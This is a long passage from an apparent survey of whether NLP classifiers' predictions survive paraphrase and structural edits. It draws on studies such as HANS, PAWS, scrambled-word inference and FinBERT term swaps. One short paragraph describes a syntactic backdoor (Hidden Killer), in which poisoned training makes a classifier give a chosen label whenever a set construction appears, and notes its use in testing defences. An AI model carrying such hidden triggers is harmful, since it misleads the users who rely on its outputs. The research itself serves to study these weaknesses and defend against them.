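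Grammar also affects emphasis. "The film is slow but moving" and "The film is moving but slow" contain the same words and are true in the same circumstances. The first sounds like a recommendation and the second like a complaint, because "but" gives more weight to what follows it. An attack that reorders clauses can therefore shift the balance of a mixed review without adding or removing any criticism.

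Third, rewording can shift blame. *More than Words* (Greene and Resnik, 2009) compares two descriptions of an invented event: "a soldier veered his jeep into a crowded market and killed three civilians" and "a soldier's jeep veered into a crowded market, causing three civilian deaths". The words are nearly the same, but a prosecutor would choose the first and a defence lawyer the second. Ronald Reagan said of the Iran-Contra scandal that "Mistakes were made", using the passive to avoid saying who made them.

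Greene and Resnik tested this effect with short news stories about killings. Each story had three possible headlines, such as:

- "Man suffocates 24-year-old woman"
- "Suffocation kills 24-year-old woman"
- "24-year-old woman is suffocated"

The 31 participants read a story and one of its headlines, then rated how sympathetic the headline was to the killer. They rated active headlines with a human subject as significantly less sympathetic than either other form (p < 0.001 for both). In a related test, 18 other people rated how likely each sentence's subject was to have chosen to be involved. The more deliberate the act sounded, the less sympathetic the headline seemed, with a correlation of −0.78.

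Every participant had read who the killer was, so the experiment shows that a sentence's construction can change a reader's impression even when the reader knows the facts. However, the second and third headlines also leave out the killer. Greene and Resnik didn't test a full passive, such as "Woman is suffocated by man", which would have the same truth conditions as the active headline. Their result therefore applies most directly to rewrites that drop the person responsible, as automatic passives sometimes do.

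They also used grammar to classify web documents as for or against the death penalty. Their features combined a verb with its grammatical role, such as whether "kill" had a direct object. With features built from 14 verbs of killing and related nouns, the classifier was 82.1% accurate on websites not used in training, compared with 68.4% for an equal number of common word pairs. Features from a list of 117 verbs raised accuracy to 88.1%, compared with 72.0% for word pairs.

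Greene and Resnik didn't test the same verbs without their grammatical roles, so part of this gain may come from choosing relevant verbs. Still, if writers on the two sides use different constructions for the same events, a fully structurally invariant classifier would lose useful evidence.

### Which labels should survive a paraphrase?

Whether a paraphrase should leave the prediction alone depends on what the label describes.

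| The label depends on | Examples | What a changed prediction means |
|---|---|---|
| Truth conditions | Entailment, who sued whom | At least one of the two predictions is wrong |
| Framing | Sentiment, stance | Possibly an error, so people need to label the rewrite |
| Origin | Human or AI author, the speaker's health | Possibly a correct response to new or missing evidence |

Full invariance is clearly required only when the label depends on truth conditions. Two sentences with the same truth conditions entail the same things, so a difference in style can't justify different labels. Even then, the experimenter has to make sure that the truth conditions are the same, as the sentences about languages show.

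For sentiment and stance, we can reasonably expect the label to survive most rewrites, but it doesn't logically have to. Moving "in watching a child suffer" to the front of a sentence shouldn't turn a negative review into a positive one. But changing "slow but moving" to "moving but slow" might change a reader's verdict, and then the classifier's label should change too. We can't settle such cases by comparing truth conditions, so we need people to label them.

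When a label describes a text's origin, a paraphrase can change the correct label even if every reader agrees that the meaning is the same. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespeare-era English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

Detectors of AI-written text raise a harder problem, because people may disagree about the correct label. If a language model paraphrases a paragraph by a human author, the result could be labeled human or AI. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025), a benchmark for such detectors, uses both labels. In one task, the detector has to separate human paraphrases of human text from AI paraphrases of human text, and the AI paraphrases count as AI-written. In another, it has to separate AI paraphrases of human text from AI paraphrases of AI text, and the same AI paraphrases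 of human text count as human.

RADAR, the best of the eleven detectors, had an AUC of about 0.65 on the first of these tasks and 0.63 on the second when given one sentence at a time. It therefore tended to score AI paraphrases of human text as more machine-like than human paraphrases, but less machine-like than AI paraphrases of AI text. This ordering is sensible for text of mixed origin. Zha and colleagues conclude that detectors fail on paraphrased human writing, but the size of that failure depends on who counts as the author, which no detector can decide from the text.

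The label is less in doubt when an AI writes a text and then paraphrases it. RADAR's AUC for separating human originals from AI text was about 0.80, and it stayed near that level after three rounds of AI paraphrasing. Most of the other detectors did little better than guessing on either task, so we learn little from whether their performance changed.

In medicine, a rewrite can leave the correct label unchanged but remove the evidence for it. Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond surface form*, studied classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease from a person's description of a picture. Patients tend to use more pronouns in place of nouns. In 156 English transcripts, half of them from patients, the average ratio of pronouns to nouns was 1.10 for patients and 0.60 for the others. The researchers used a language model to turn each transcript into summaries of three lengths and a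 "storyboard", a list of scenes. In the long summaries, the ratios were almost equal, at 0.23 for patients and 0.21 for the others.

They then trained a new BERT classifier on each version. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to patients and non-patients.

| Version of the English transcripts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.802 |
| Long summary | 0.702 |
| Short summary | 0.695 |
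| Storyboard | 0.694 |
| Medium summary | 0.668 |

All four rewritten versions scored significantly lower than the originals but well above the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. On a Portuguese collection of only 23 patients, the score rose from 0.616 to 0.662 after translation into English and conversion to storyboards. Phelps and colleagues conclude that classifiers can detect the disease from meaning alone.

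The results suggest that what patients say is useful evidence, as well as how they say it. But they don't test invariance, because each classifier was trained on the same kind of text it later classified. A classifier trained on the original transcripts might change many of its predictions if given the summaries. The only check on meaning was an average embedding similarity of 0.59 to 0.67 for the English texts, and a summary leaves out details by design. The ten-point loss could therefore come from missing content as well as missing grammatical clues.

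Paraphrasing a transcript does not change the patient's diagnosis, so a changed prediction may well be wrong. But it may also be the best guess available from the paraphrased text. Requiring a screening tool to ignore pronouns would make it more stable under paraphrase but probably worse at finding patients.

### What a sound validity test requires

Human judges need to label the rewrites that fooled the classifier, because these are likely to be worse than the program's average output. They should label each rewrite without seeing the original, which would reveal the expected label. A separate group can then compare the two versions and say whether they mean the same thing. Researchers need both judgments to distinguish a rewrite like "Gargantuan character interaction" from a real paraphrase.

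The same people should also label unaltered originals, mixed in with the rewrites. If A(x) is the share of judgements that match the official label on the originals and A(x′) is the share on the rewrites, the damage due to rewriting is

A(x) − A(x′).

In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, this control removed 40% of the apparent damage. The originals should be the reviews the attack started from, since an attack may succeed most often on reviews that were already ambiguous.

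Finally, the experimenter should report how often the judges disagreed. When Tonni and colleagues asked three people to rate the same 315 texts for suspicion, all three gave the same rating to only 43. People usually agree more easily on sentiment labels, but a majority vote can still hide a change. If all five judges call the original review positive and only three say the same of the rewrite, the majority label stays the same although the review has become less clear. A drop in a classifier's confidence on that rewrite is then much like the drop in agreement among the judges.

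A panel of readers can't supply the right label for a text's origin, because the text alone doesn't determine who wrote it. The experimenter needs a record of who wrote and rewrote each text, and must decide before the test how to label texts with more than one author.

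## Do classifiers miss changes of meaning when the surface stays similar?

A paraphrase attack succeeds only when a prediction changes, so it can't detect obstinate errors, where a classifier's prediction stays the same when it should have changed. To find these errors, researchers have to make edits that barely change the wording but change the correct label. For example, Chen and colleagues replaced "difference" with "sameness".

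### Same words, different meaning

Researchers often train detectors of duplicate questions on a collection of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) report in *PAWS* that only about 1,000 of these pairs contain the same words in a different order, and that 80% of those are duplicates. A classifier trained on this collection can therefore do well by treating any two questions with the same words as duplicates.

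Zhang and colleagues built pairs that break this rule. Their program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two adjectives or two place names, and used a language model to discard unnatural results. For example, it turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" For sentences from Wikipedia, they also used back-translation to produce pairs that differ in word order but usually keep the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. The full collection has 108,463 pairs.

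After training on the Quora questions, BERT classified 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs correctly but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are true paraphrases, so labeling every pair "duplicate" would have worked almost as well. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on ordinary pairs. A bag-of-words model improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS. Evidently BERT could use word order, but few of the original Quora training pairs required it.

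McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found the same weakness in textual entailment. They suspected that classifiers assume a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. In one narrower version of this shortcut, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. In another, it is a complete phrase or clause from the premise's parse tree. Their test, HANS, has 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer for only half the templates.

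BERT, trained on a standard collection of entailment problems called MNLI, reached 84% accuracy on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it was at least 95% accurate when the shortcuts worked. The table shows its accuracy when they failed, where guessing would score 50%.

| Shortcut | Example that BERT should reject | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 16% |
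| Run of words | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" | 4% |
| Complete clause | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" | 16% |

Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the premise entailed the hypothesis, so the shortcuts probably didn't cause their mistakes.

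The results for passives show why paraphrase tests miss this problem. BERT correctly accepted every valid inference like the one from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". It also accepted every invalid inference like the one from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers". Someone who tested only the valid passives would have concluded that BERT handled the change of voice perfectly.

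Training on MNLI encourages classifiers to use the same-words rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the contradicting examples have a negation only in the premise, and a classifier can handle those with a separate rule about words like "not".

### Scrambled sentences

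In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words of the premise and the hypothesis separately, so that no word stayed in its original position. One premise about boats near fashionable bars became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily". RoBERTa-large, a classifier trained on MNLI, still labelled this premise as entailing the equally scrambled hypothesis.

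For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa gave the original correct label to at least one of 100 shuffles, although its ordinary accuracy was only 90.6%. This figure means very little, because a program that picked one of the three labels at random would score almost 100%. Its chance of missing 100 times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰⁰. The measure has the same weakness as a broken rate.

A better measure is the average share of shuffles for which the model still predicts the correct label, counting only pairs it classified correctly before shuffling. This share was 70.7% for RoBERTa, while random guessing would give 33% and a pure bag-of-words model 100%. Older models were closer to a bag of words, with 80.0% for a bidirectional LSTM and 84.2% for InferSent, a related model. RoBERTa's result was similar on a Chinese collection (72.6%). Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa only on scrambled pairs and tested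 it on normal sentences, where it scored 87.7%, three points below the version trained on normal text.

A classifier that keeps its label on scrambled text isn't strictly making an obstinate error, though, because a scrambled sentence has no truth conditions to determine a new correct label. Sinha and colleagues call the task "technically undefined" for such input. Their results are strong evidence of structural invariance, but only tests like PAWS and HANS show that this invariance leads to wrong answers.

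Sinha and colleagues want classifiers to be uncertain about scrambled text, so they trained RoBERTa with an added term that rewarded uncertainty on shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. A classifier that gave every scrambled pair the same label would score about the same. RoBERTa may therefore have learned to recognise scrambled text without becoming more sensitive to word order in normal sentences.

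Two experts also labelled 200 scrambled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because Sinha and colleagues had selected shuffles that it labelled correctly. The experts' scores show that the task is hard for people, but they can't be fairly compared with RoBERTa's.

### When the words are enough

One reply is that keeping the label may be sensible. In another of the scrambled pairs, the original premise was "He and his associates weren't operating at the level of metaphor", and the hypothesis was nearly the same sentence, with "were" instead of "weren't". After scrambling, still only one of the two sentences contains "n't", so contradiction remains the best guess. A person who had to pick a label would probably choose it too.

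In a more extreme example, *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether language models could extract the answers to competition mathematics problems from written reasoning with its words shuffled. The models scored between 62% and 90%, but less than 3% when random words replaced the reasoning. For this task, most of the useful information is in the words themselves rather than their order.

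Whether the words are enough depends on the benchmark, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found with eight recent language models. They compared MNLI with ANLI, a harder collection whose writers tried to fool strong classifiers. Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives an edit:

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_clean is the accuracy on intact text, s_pert the accuracy on edited text and c the accuracy expected from guessing. With shuffled words, four open models kept 32% to 52% of their performance on MNLI, but at most 27% on any of ANLI's three parts. The same models therefore looked fairly tolerant of scrambling on one benchmark and heavily dependent on word order on the other. Among other standard tasks, shuffling did the most damage to judgements of grammar and relatively little to the sentiment of film reviews.

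The figures from Sinha and colleagues imply that RoBERTa averaged about 67% accuracy on shuffled MNLI pairs, or an R of about 59%. The newer models lost more, which suggests that they depend more on word order. But the comparison is rough, because RoBERTa had trained on MNLI and the newer models had not, and the two studies shuffled the words differently.

Damaged text also pushes language models towards a default answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single label to 87% of MNLI problems, up from 52%. For models whose scores were available, they corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest. Without such a correction, a label may stay unchanged only because it is the model's default for text it can't interpret.

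To see which cues survive shuffling, they trained a simple classifier that read only the hypothesis. It was 54.3% accurate on MNLI, well above the 33% expected from guessing, partly because "not" and "never" often signal a contradiction. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of OLMo 3 32B, one of the open models, by 10.2 percentage points less on the problems that this classifier solved than on the rest.

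The models might also have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new problems, some that imitated MNLI's style and others that avoided its known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style problems (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the other problems. This experiment removed words instead of shuffling them, and most problems had only one human check, but the results are still good evidence that a model's tolerance of damaged text depends on the cues in the benchmark.

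The reply therefore holds for much of MNLI and for many film reviews, but it doesn't justify classifiers' failures on PAWS and HANS, where the words alone don't determine the label.

### Opposite terms in financial news

Sentiment classifiers can also miss a change in a single important word. Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, tested FinBERT on sentences with financial terms replaced by their opposites, such as "profit" with "loss" and "revenue" with "cost". They began with 657 sentences from financial news and tweets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, selected 317 that named a company and included a performance figure, then replaced the terms and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. FinBERT gave 288 of the 317 edited sentences the same label as the originals, which they report as a success rate of 90.85%.

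Each sentence had only one edited version, so repeated attempts didn't inflate this figure. But it counts unchanged labels, which aren't necessarily errors. Cioboata and Bildea report no human relabelling of the edited sentences, and they didn't check FinBERT's original predictions against the official labels. If FinBERT mislabelled the original sentence and the edit truly reversed its meaning, the unchanged label would be correct. A change from positive to neutral also counts as a failed attack, even if the correct new label is negative.

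The three published examples show that some replacements reverse the sentiment more clearly than others.

| Edit | Does the sentiment reverse? | FinBERT's label |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings dropped → losses dropped | Yes, from bad news to good | Stayed negative |
| Operating profit grew → operating loss grew | Yes, from good news to bad | Changed to negative |
| Operating profit rose → operating cost rose | Probably, from good news to bad | Stayed positive |

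Replacing "revenue" with "cost" is the kind of edit least certain to change a sentence's sentiment. Higher costs are bad news if nothing else changes, but costs also rise when a company sells more or opens new factories, so some readers would call a sentence about rising costs neutral. FinBERT also labelled four of the original sentences neutral, and swapping a term in a neutral sentence need not change its sentiment.

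These problems probably don't explain most of the result. Even if a fifth of the edits (63) failed to change the correct label, and FinBERT kept its label on all of them, it still kept its label on 225 of the other 254, or 89%. If half the edits (158) were invalid, the figure would be 130 of 159, or 82%. The same calculation applies to originals that FinBERT misclassified, and there were probably few of those, because one of the three sources of sentences was also part of its training data. That overlap may also have made FinBERT less sensitive to a changed word in a sentence it had been trained on.

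Cioboata and Bildea think FinBERT gives too much attention to numbers and verbs such as "dropped". The examples fit this explanation, but they didn't measure the model's attention. They also argue that changes in the token count don't matter, since the success rate was 91.67% when the count changed and 90.82% when it didn't. Given the published percentages, the first figure must represent 11 of only 12 sentences.

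### How one classifier makes both errors

Paraphrases in the study by Leippold and Can Turetken often flipped FinBERT's predictions, so those predictions aren't simply hard to change. If a classifier relies on a word that usually accompanies the correct label, its prediction can change when a paraphrase removes the word but preserves the meaning, and can stay the same when a small edit changes the meaning but keeps the word.

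Suppose a simple classifier starts with a score of −1, adds 2 for "rose" and 0.5 for "profit", and subtracts 0.5 for "loss". It predicts "positive" if the final score is zero or more.

| Sentence | Score | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit rose to €145m from €112m. | 1.5 | positive | positive |
| Loss rose to €145m from €112m. | 0.5 | positive | negative |
| Profit was €145m, against €112m last year. | −0.5 | negative | positive |

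The error on the second sentence is obstinate and the error on the third is fickle, and both come from the large weight on "rose". Different weights could fix these three sentences, but no set of weights can handle all four combinations of "profit" or "loss" with "rose" or "fell". If the rest of the sentence stays the same, adding up word scores always gives

s(profit rose) + s(loss fell) = s(profit fell) + s(loss rose).

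The correct labels require both scores on the left to be zero or more and both scores on the right to be below zero, which is impossible. The classifier therefore has to consider the noun and the verb together. BERT and FinBERT can do this, but if losses rarely rise in the training data, "rose" alone will usually give the right answer.

In one of McCoy and colleagues' experiments, training BERT to reject invalid inferences from passive sentences made it reject valid ones too. They added HANS-style examples to its training data, including invalid passive inferences but no valid ones. Before this training, BERT accepted every passive inference in HANS, valid or not. Afterward, it rejected every valid one, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. When the training data covered all 30 HANS templates, BERT scored close to 100% on HANS.

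A model's embeddings can also favour both errors. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version with the roles swapped ("The author saved the lawyer"). They tested 94 sets of sentences on four older models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. In all four, the embedding of the original was typically closer to that of the role-swapped version than to that of the passive. A version with synonyms, "The attorney rescued the writer", was further away than either.

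Unlike the embeddings, the 117 participants rated the passive and synonym versions about equally similar to the original, and the role-swapped version much less similar. A classifier that uses these embeddings therefore starts with inputs that overstate a harmless edit and understate an important one. Extra training may correct this, because Denning and colleagues found parts of BERT's attention mechanism that reliably tracked who did what to whom, whatever the construction.

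### Do newer models still have this problem?

The results of 2019 still hold for small classifiers. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model trained on MNLI in the ordinary way scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS examples where the same-words rule fails. A method for removing shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, only slightly better than guessing. FinBERT has the same basic design as BERT, so its trouble with "loss" isn't surprising.

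Newer language models are sensitive to word order, at least in their deeper layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two models represent the same set of sentences. The average similarity was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, and 0.22 when it received scrambled sentences. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did. The models seem to represent the words first and their order in later layers.

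But a model can detect that a sentence is scrambled without tracking who did what to whom, since swapping the roles can leave a grammatical sentence, such as "The author saved the lawyer". In a related result, *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that language models given scrambled expressions in Chinese, Japanese or Korean often worked out the meaning but failed to restore the exact order. They did worse on verb-object combinations, which depend on direction, than on parallel phrases.

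Current large models are much better at entailment than BERT was. The eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested were 93% to 98% accurate on the new problems without MNLI's usual cues when the text was intact. This is strong evidence that they can draw inferences without those cues, but the problems weren't designed to test swapped roles. A direct test would give a model both "The regulator was sued by the bank" and "The bank was sued by the regulator", and count a success only if it identified the claimant correctly in both.

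## Why do models learn sentence structure as a cue?

Training adjusts a classifier to predict the labels in its training data using any cue that works. If a construction appears mostly with one label, relying on it reduces training errors, even if it has nothing to do with the label's meaning. Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation. For example, BERT apparently learned from McCoy and colleagues' training examples that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

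### How a construction becomes a cue

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive film reviews, and 80% of the negative reviews but only 20% of the positive ones contain a passive verb.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a passive | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Without a passive | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A program that checks only for a passive would label 80% of these reviews correctly. The cue is this good partly because the classes are equal in size. If only one review in five were negative, only half of the reviews with a passive would be negative (negative reviews with a passive would make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of all reviews, and positive ones with a passive would make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16).

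Words alone are often enough for a classifier, as RoBERTa's results on scrambled sentences suggest, but the construction helps when the words are unclear. For example, if the words determine the label for three-quarters of the reviews and give no hint for the rest, a classifier that uses only words has to guess on the last quarter. It gets half of that quarter wrong, so its error rate is 12.5%. If it uses the construction for those reviews and gets only a fifth of them wrong, its error rate drops to 5%.

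Most classifiers add up the evidence, so a sentence's construction affects the prediction even when its words are informative. Suppose the words of a review favour "positive" by 3 to 1. In this training set, the absence of a passive also favours "positive" by 4 to 1, while a passive favours "negative" by 4 to 1. If words and construction are independent within each class, we can multiply the odds. The odds of "positive" are then 12 to 1 (92%) without a passive and 3 to 4 (43%) with one. Rewriting the review in the passive therefore flips the prediction, an error that occurs even though the classifier has correctly learned the statistics of its training data.

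*UNMASK* gives a formal definition. A label y and an attribute a are spuriously correlated in the training data if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

In the example, the two sides are 80% and 50%. The definition is broad enough to also cover the word "excellent", which a sentiment classifier should use. The correlations that matter here are those that a rewrite can break without changing the correct label.

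Real datasets contain strong cues in their wording, as the classifier given only MNLI's hypotheses showed. SNLI, another set of entailment problems, contains them too. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small classifier was 89.4% accurate on SNLI when given both sentences and 61.6% accurate when given only the hypothesis. These cues may be words, grammar or both.

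Models don't necessarily use every cue in the data, though. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this in *UNMASK*. They had a language model remove a pattern from a text without changing the correct label, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern fell. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it made the odds of a contradiction ten times as high. On two collections of film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 word patterns tested. This is partly to be expected, because an edited review that keeps its sentiment has to express it in some other way.

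When two cues fit the training labels equally well, the data give no reason to prefer the intended one. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. Given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. The author repeated the experiment with pairs drawn from 37 features, including passive voice and sentence complexity, and gave each feature a single "strength" score. These scores predicted which feature the fine-tuned model would follow in 92.4% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies could therefore learn a quirk of style that its examples of lying happen to share. The author expects at least one of the conclusions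 to be wrong, but is about 80% confident in the overall story.

### Part-of-speech templates tied to subjects

Writing style varies by topic. Shaib, a researcher at Northeastern University, told MIT News (Zewe) that a model trained on news learns the structure of news sentences as well as their meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tests whether language models then treat sentence structure as a sign of the topic. It describes structure with part-of-speech templates, which list the type of each word in order. The template for "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. These templates are more detailed than SCPN's parse templates, which specify only the top of the grammatical tree.

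Shaib and colleagues built a training set from Wikipedia facts that each link two things, such as Paris and France. The facts covered 17 relations, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, and each relation had its own template. A country fact, for example, read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that no phrase like "is located in" would reveal the topic. They then fine-tuned the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 of these examples.

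In the test, the model had to supply the second half of each fact in response to five types of prompt.

| Prompt type | Change from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | New words, same template and meaning | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | Opposite words, same template | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
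| Disfluent | Random words, same template | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | New template, same meaning | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

Each type had an in-domain version, which used the template from training, and a cross-domain version, which used the template of another relation. For example, a cross-domain prompt might ask for the country of Paris using a template that was used only for genres in training. The table gives accuracy for OLMo-2 models that had already been instruction-tuned.

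| Model and template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, in-domain | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B, cross-domain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B, in-domain | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B, cross-domain | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B, in-domain | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B, cross-domain | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

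The 13B model scored 0.93 on both synonym and antonym prompts when they used the template from training. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But it's unclear what the right answer to an antonym prompt is. The example above replaces two words with their antonyms. If Paris lacks a detachment from France, it is connected to France, so "France" is a reasonable answer. Shaib and colleagues list no correct answer for "Where is Paris undefined?", a simpler antonym prompt.

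The drop in accuracy between templates is stronger evidence. When the 13B model had to complete the same facts with another relation's template, its accuracy on exact prompts fell from 0.94 to 0.40. Across all six models tested, including three without instruction training, the average drop was 0.51. Some wrong answers fit the borrowed template. For example, one template had always been used to ask what kind of thing something was. With that template, the 7B model completed a sentence about Tarn-et-Garonne, a part of France, with "river" instead of "France".

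That answer is false, but the model had some reason to name a kind of thing. Paris has an "association" with many things besides France, and the wording doesn't specify which one to name. In training, the template was often the best clue. The experiment therefore shows that models readily learn a link between form and subject when it is useful, but it doesn't show that they prefer form when the meaning is clear.

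Results on the disfluent prompts also suggest that the models needed more than the template. These prompts keep the sequence of word types but replace nearly every word. In the best-known example from Shaib and colleagues, a model may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the fine-tuned models usually failed on such prompts, with in-domain accuracy of only 0.13 to 0.24. The synonym prompts keep some of the original words, such as "is" and "to have a", which may have helped the models. Shaib and colleagues caution that syntax and meaning are difficult to separate completely in practice.

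The paraphrase prompts are the most relevant to structural invariance. The example keeps the words "fundamental association" but changes the construction around them. In-domain, paraphrasing lowered the 1B model's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.53, but the 13B model's only from 0.94 to 0.84. Larger models were much more accurate on familiar facts in unfamiliar constructions, unless training had tied the construction to something else.

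Someone who controls the training data can also deliberately create a structural cue. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, trained classifiers that behaved normally on most text but gave a chosen label to almost every sentence with a particular construction, whatever the sentence meant. Researchers still use this attack to test defences, for example in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

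### Mixed results for existing models

Ordinary training data can tie constructions to tasks too. FlanV2, a large collection of instructions used to train language models, puts each dataset's items into a fixed set of request templates. Shaib and colleagues tested four existing models on two of its datasets, Sentiment140 (identifying the sentiment of tweets) and E-SNLI (entailment problems).

They couldn't know which templates each model had seen with which item, so they used the model's answers as a substitute. If a model answered an item correctly with the exact wording of a template, they counted that template as in-domain for the item. If it answered incorrectly, they counted the template as cross-domain. They then tried the other four prompt types. The table shows in-domain accuracy first, then cross-domain accuracy.

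| Model | Sentiment140, synonym | Sentiment140, antonym | E-SNLI, synonym | E-SNLI, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 |

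According to Shaib and colleagues, a model that relies on a link between syntax and subject should do well in-domain on every prompt that keeps the template, even a nonsensical one, and much worse cross-domain. None of the four models fits this well. On Sentiment140, OLMo-2 and the two GPT models lost a lot of accuracy cross-domain on synonym prompts, but their in-domain scores on antonyms were no higher than 0.50. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 0.89 on both antonym and disfluent prompts, which make no sense, but only 0.44 on synonyms. Llama-4's E-SNLI scores barely changed between domains, which Shaib and colleagues attribute to memorised answers.

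The way they define the domains could also produce a drop without any reliance on syntax. If one phrasing confuses a model about a particular tweet, the model gets the exact version wrong and the template counts as cross-domain. The synonym version is worded similarly and will probably confuse the model again. This lowers the cross-domain score, but the cause could be anything about that template, including its words. The samples may also have been tiny. GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one-eighth and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one-ninth, as they would be if the scores were averages over eight and nine prompts, respectively.

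Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because OLMo-2 is the only one of these models they know was trained on the two datasets. They also didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

The antonym prompts for Sentiment140, at least, have a clear meaning. One is "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", and the expected answer for a positive tweet is still "positive". A model that gives this answer has ignored the "not", so it gets credit for an error. GPT-4o-mini gave the expected answer in two of three published examples. It may have done so because the question resembled familiar ones, or because "not" is unusual in such a question and the model treated it as a mistake.

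### Tracing a change of voice through a model

All these studies infer what a model relies on from its outputs. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, also looked inside the model. They asked four open models to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from 1 to 7, then asked again with the statements rewritten. One statement was "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry." A language model wrote the passive versions, and 194 remained after the researchers checked them by hand.

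The models answered each prompt 30 times. Huang and colleagues split the variance of the scores into three parts: differences between statements, differences between wordings of the same statement, and random differences between repeated answers. A part with variance V causes a typical difference of √(2V) points. The table applies this formula to their results for the passive.

| Model | Active to passive | Repeating the same prompt | Changing the statement |
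|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.11 | 0.32 | 2.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.62 | 0.32 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.03 |

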